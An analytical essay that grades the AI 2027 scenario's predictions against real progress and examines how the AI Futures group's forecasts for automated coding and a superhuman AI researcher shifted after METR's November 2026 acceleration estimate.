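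### Grading the scenario against events

*AI 2027* gives dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and much else. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares them with what happened and gives each one a pace-of-progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

The simplest way to calculate the pace is to divide actual progress by predicted progress. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace was about 0.2. Another way is to divide predicted time by actual time. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion two months after publication. It took about six months,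 so the pace was about a third.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the multipliers within categories, then across them. Variants of this method gave 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered those figures a worse guide, but the choice of average matters about as much as any event in the following six months.

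A pace can be turned into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar:

new date = April 2025 + months from publication to the event in the scenario / pace

The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, from about 21 to about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those times become 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

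Stretching the forecast's calendar lengthens the takeoff and the time before it by the same proportion, but a later takeoff need not be a slower one. Kokotajlo's own median forecast at the time was that coding would be automated in 2029, later than this method suggested, and that the takeoff would then last about one year instead of two.

By August 2026, the estimated pace of real progress had risen. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures the group included and how it averaged them. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

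The two grades are not strictly comparable because the group dropped older predictions from the second one, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where actual results had fallen far behind the forecast, and for late-2025 computing power. Some of the rise from 65% may come from that change rather than from faster progress.

The scenario's story fared unevenly too. The group thought its early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, was very close to the mark. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power, and there was no sign of this. It was nearly right to put Chinese models about six months behind the leading American company, as the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about four months. The scenario also expected the leading company to be secure against major criminal groups and insiders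 by mid-2026, but the group thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was.

### What one average hides

The measures in the first grading disagreed widely.

| Measure | In the scenario or model | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
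| 80% time horizon, against a typical run of the April 2025 model | Pace of 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve on the group's original graph | Pace of 1 | 0.66 |

The last two rows describe the same AI systems. The group had drawn its original graph incorrectly, so its curve rose faster than the model's typical runs did. Time horizons were a third behind schedule when measured against the graph but slightly ahead when measured against the model. The forecast has no single grade because the group had published two different predictions.

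The prediction for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to software research, held up worst. By the group's scoring, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Most of the shortfall arose because the group, after writing the scenario, lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the scenario.

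In August the group said its biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. But public attention, a company's valuation and a benchmark close to its maximum have little bearing on when AI will automate research, while uplift matters directly because the whole takeoff depends on it. An average that weights all these measures equally can come out at 75% whether uplift is far behind or far ahead of the forecast.

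The grade for uplift changed more than that of any other measure, and it did so within three months. If METR's November estimates are right, AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario predicts for five months later. Under the grading method, that would mean 24 months of the scenario's progress took 19 months, a pace of about 1.26 times the scenario's. Uplift was also the measure on which the graders had the least data.

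By contrast, Naam finds that the 80% time horizon on tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. Both findings could be true if AI greatly speeds up researchers who check and redirect it but still fails too often to complete long tasks alone. In that case, the scenario's timing would be about right for research assistance but too early for the autonomy that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) requires.

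### The surprise of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic implies that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues compared this with forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had given a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

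In August, Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift was 2, and he expected the uplift minus 1 to double every five months, which gives an uplift of about 2.5 by November. If AI sped up everything else researchers do by the same factor, the usual conversion from labour uplift to overall acceleration would give only 1.3 to 1.4. Reaching 1.7 would take a labour uplift of four to six. Either the August inputs were much too low or METR's estimate is too high.

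An outcome with a 4% probability should still happen one time in 25, so it doesn't prove that a model is wrong. How far it should change a forecaster's mind depends on the alternatives. Suppose that a forecaster had given a 10% chance to the model badly underestimating AI's help, and that in this case an acceleration of 1.7 was as likely as not. The chance that the model was at fault, after seeing the acceleration, is

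(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 58%

A fairly small doubt beforehand thus becomes the leading explanation.

The calculation treats 1.7 as an observation, but that figure is an estimate with a wide range. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3. AI's part of that would be about 1.2, which is no higher than the August inputs imply.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that forecasters who changed their dates in November were mostly making changes they should have made months earlier.

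### New dates for a superhuman AI researcher

The November update's forecast of SAR in 2027 draws on several methods.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
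| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027, if software progress runs away |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The research taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, without accelerating further. A rough reconstruction shows why this still gives an early date. Suppose that AI matched the company's median researcher in September 2026, leaving it 3.1 standard deviations behind the best, and that effective compute had previously grown tenfold a year. At that pace, closing the gap would take 2.1 years with Lifland's August estimate of how quickly taste improves, or 1.6 years with Kokotajlo's. At 1.9 times that pace, it would take 13 or 10 months, which puts SAR in October or July 2027. Lifland and colleagues get July or September, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty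 in the parameters.

This method assumes that the measured acceleration applies to research taste as well as to the well-specified tasks METR's estimate is based on, but it does not assume an intelligence explosion. If taste has kept improving at its old pace, the waits return to 1.6 and 2.1 years and SAR moves to 2028.

The capabilities index method reasons that if AI went from giving little help to speeding up progress 1.7 times within about a year, each extra point on the index must have multiplied uplift by a growing factor. Extending that factor's growth in a straight line gives December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if AI was giving no meaningful help 12 months ago. The method is fragile because it extrapolates the rate of change of another rate, and the five-month gap between its two dates comes entirely from disagreement about past uplift.

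Anthropic's automation ratings give a similar date by a separate method, which extrapolates the share of the company's work at each level of automation. If the ratio of work that Claude leads to work that it doesn't kept growing as it did between February and August 2026, Claude would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027. But a SAR has to work without people, and none of the August work was at that level, so the late-2027 date depends on a level of automation that still had no starting value to extrapolate from.

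Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software intelligence explosion. SAR comes before superintelligence, so the forecast places it in 2027. This date depends on the explosion happening, so someone who gives an explosion a 60% chance can base at most 60% of their forecast on this model and needs another way to date SAR in the remaining cases.

Labour uplift gives the latest date, mid-2028. The authors reach it by extending the productivity gains that staff report, assuming exponential growth. They see reasons to think that an exponential curve is too cautious, and also that staff exaggerate their gains. These errors would push the date in opposite directions, and the authors don't say which is larger. If the gain that Anthropic's staff report kept tripling every six months, as it did between April and October 2026, it would be around 500-fold by mid-2028,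 far more than people could judge from experience.

### Filtering the simulations

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's existing model, with its formulas and inputs unchanged. The modellers took its Monte Carlo runs, each a possible history of AI, and discarded those that did not match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026. The new forecast is the median SAR date among the remaining runs.

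Under Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 histories reach that level, and those that do have unusual inputs. In the median history that reaches it, AI had the research taste of the company's median researcher by September 2026, a higher level than the simple taste method usually assumes. AI also keeps speeding up its own development in these histories, which the simple method leaves out. Together, these two differences bring SAR forward by five to seven months.

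The forecast for SAR moves later when the modellers also require an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. This removes histories in which AI's contribution shot up from almost nothing, and leaves those in which it rose less steeply. Even so, going from 1.2 to 1.7 means the extra progress due to AI grew 3.5-fold in six months.

Filtering is a sound way to learn from new data if some of the model's histories resemble what is really happening. It reweights the model's histories but can't add a kind that the model never produces. Suppose that Anthropic's acceleration came from coding agents that are more useful than the model allows, and that AI's research taste is still well below the median researcher's. If the model can reach 1.7 only with good taste, AI will have good taste in every surviving history. The filtered forecast will then predict SAR too early, and nothing in the surviving histories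 will reveal the mistake.

A model that gave an event less than a 4% chance is more likely than usual to have such a gap. The paper forecasts SAR at some point in 2027, which fits the other methods better than the model's answer of February does.

### Looking for the mistake

Lifland and colleagues considered both new parameter values and changes to the model's structure to explain their error. They call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of the leading candidates for the source of the error is how they modeled coding by AI that is already close to an AC. If that is the main source, and AI's research taste is no better than they had assumed, the filtered dates for SAR are probably too early.

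Halstead pointed out two other weaknesses in August. The model's figures for computing power and staff dated from the previous December, and he had since begun to expect more investment in AI than they were based on. The figures also only roughly reflected a rumoured backlog of improvements to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) that might produce above-trend progress in 2026. Either the extra investment or the pretraining improvements could have brought more capable AI sooner and so increased its contribution to research. But the gap between an acceleration of 1.3 or 1.4 and one of 1.7 is large, and nobody has shown that these two weaknesses account for it.

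The group still uses the model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses it to estimate how much several proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would slow AI down. If companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research, SAR would arrive about two months later and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

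These estimates compare a model run with the policy to one without it. If SAR comes six months too early in both runs, the error cancels, but an error in how strongly research depends on the newest models does not, because the waiting period works by withholding those models. Lifland therefore describes the delays as medians of wide distributions.

### When several methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo was reassured that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for AC. He thought the dates from the grading of *AI 2027* matched too. He made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's and moved it one month earlier. Within three months, the group moved its dates again, by much more than a month.

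The three methods were less separate than they looked. Each estimates how capable AI has to be to count as an AC, expressed as a level of effective compute, and a single simulation then works out when a company will reach that level. The methods can therefore disagree about how far away AC is, but they all use the same speed of progress, which was the subject of the November evidence. If progress is really twice as fast, all three waits shrink together and the dates agree as closely as before.

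Statistics gives a measure of how little agreement can be worth. If n estimates are equally uncertain, each with variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

Averaging three independent estimates would cut the variance to a third of a single estimate's. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average still has 87% of that variance, so the three are equivalent to about 1.15 independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation between Kokotajlo's methods, but it would be high because they share a speed and one person chose the thresholds.

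The November methods have the same weakness. Five of the six point to 2027, but the filtered model, the taste method and the capabilities index method all build on the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The automation and labour uplift methods use Anthropic's ratings of its own work and its staff's reports. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will all move later. If the methods have a correlation of 0.8, the six together provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

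Agreement between methods is more persuasive when they would fail for different reasons. For example, a measurement of research taste at another company would not be affected by any errors METR made about Anthropic's past pace.

### How the medians moved

The table follows the two forecasters who have given dates throughout. The milestones differ from row to row because the group changed what it was forecasting.

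| Published | Forecaster | Automated coding | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | | | 2028 |
| | Lifland | SC: 2030 | | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC: late 2029 | | |
| | Lifland | AC: mid-2032 | | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC: mid-2028 | | About 1.5 years earlier than before |
| | Lifland | AC: mid-2030 | | About 1.5 years earlier than before |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC: November 2027 | End of 2028 | |
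| | Lifland | AC: January 2030 | About 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Both | | 2027 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's estimate had started moving later before the first entry in the table. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that his median for the intelligence explosion went from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that his forecast was now "around 2030".

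The current definition of SAR is easier to meet than the one in *AI 2027*, so the return to 2027 is not quite a return to the original forecast.

A forecast can change a great deal without having been unreasonable, provided the earlier interval included the new view. Lifland's interval only just did. A SAR also qualifies as an AC, so if SAR arrives in 2027, AC does too. The 80% interval for AC that he gave in August began in June 2027, so his new central expectation was near the start of that interval.

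The direction of the changes is another test. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average probability they expect to have after seeing new evidence. Suppose someone gives AC a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date and thinks there is a 60% chance that the next few months' news will raise this to 40%. In the other 40% of cases, the news must lower it to 15%, because 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30. A forecaster who expects the news to shorten their timelines on average should shorten them now.

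In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and expected his next update to move that way. His next three updates all moved earlier, as did Lifland's. If each update were equally likely to move either way, all three would move in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this pattern fits Mowshowitz's complaint but is only slight evidence that the two were slow to react.

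Kokotajlo had also said in advance what would change his mind. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue at most doubled. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. By April the trends had continued and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues cited both when they moved their dates earlier, so that revision followed a rule readers could have applied themselves. He had given no such rule for the evidence that mattered most in November, a direct measurement of how much AI speeds up progress at a leading company.
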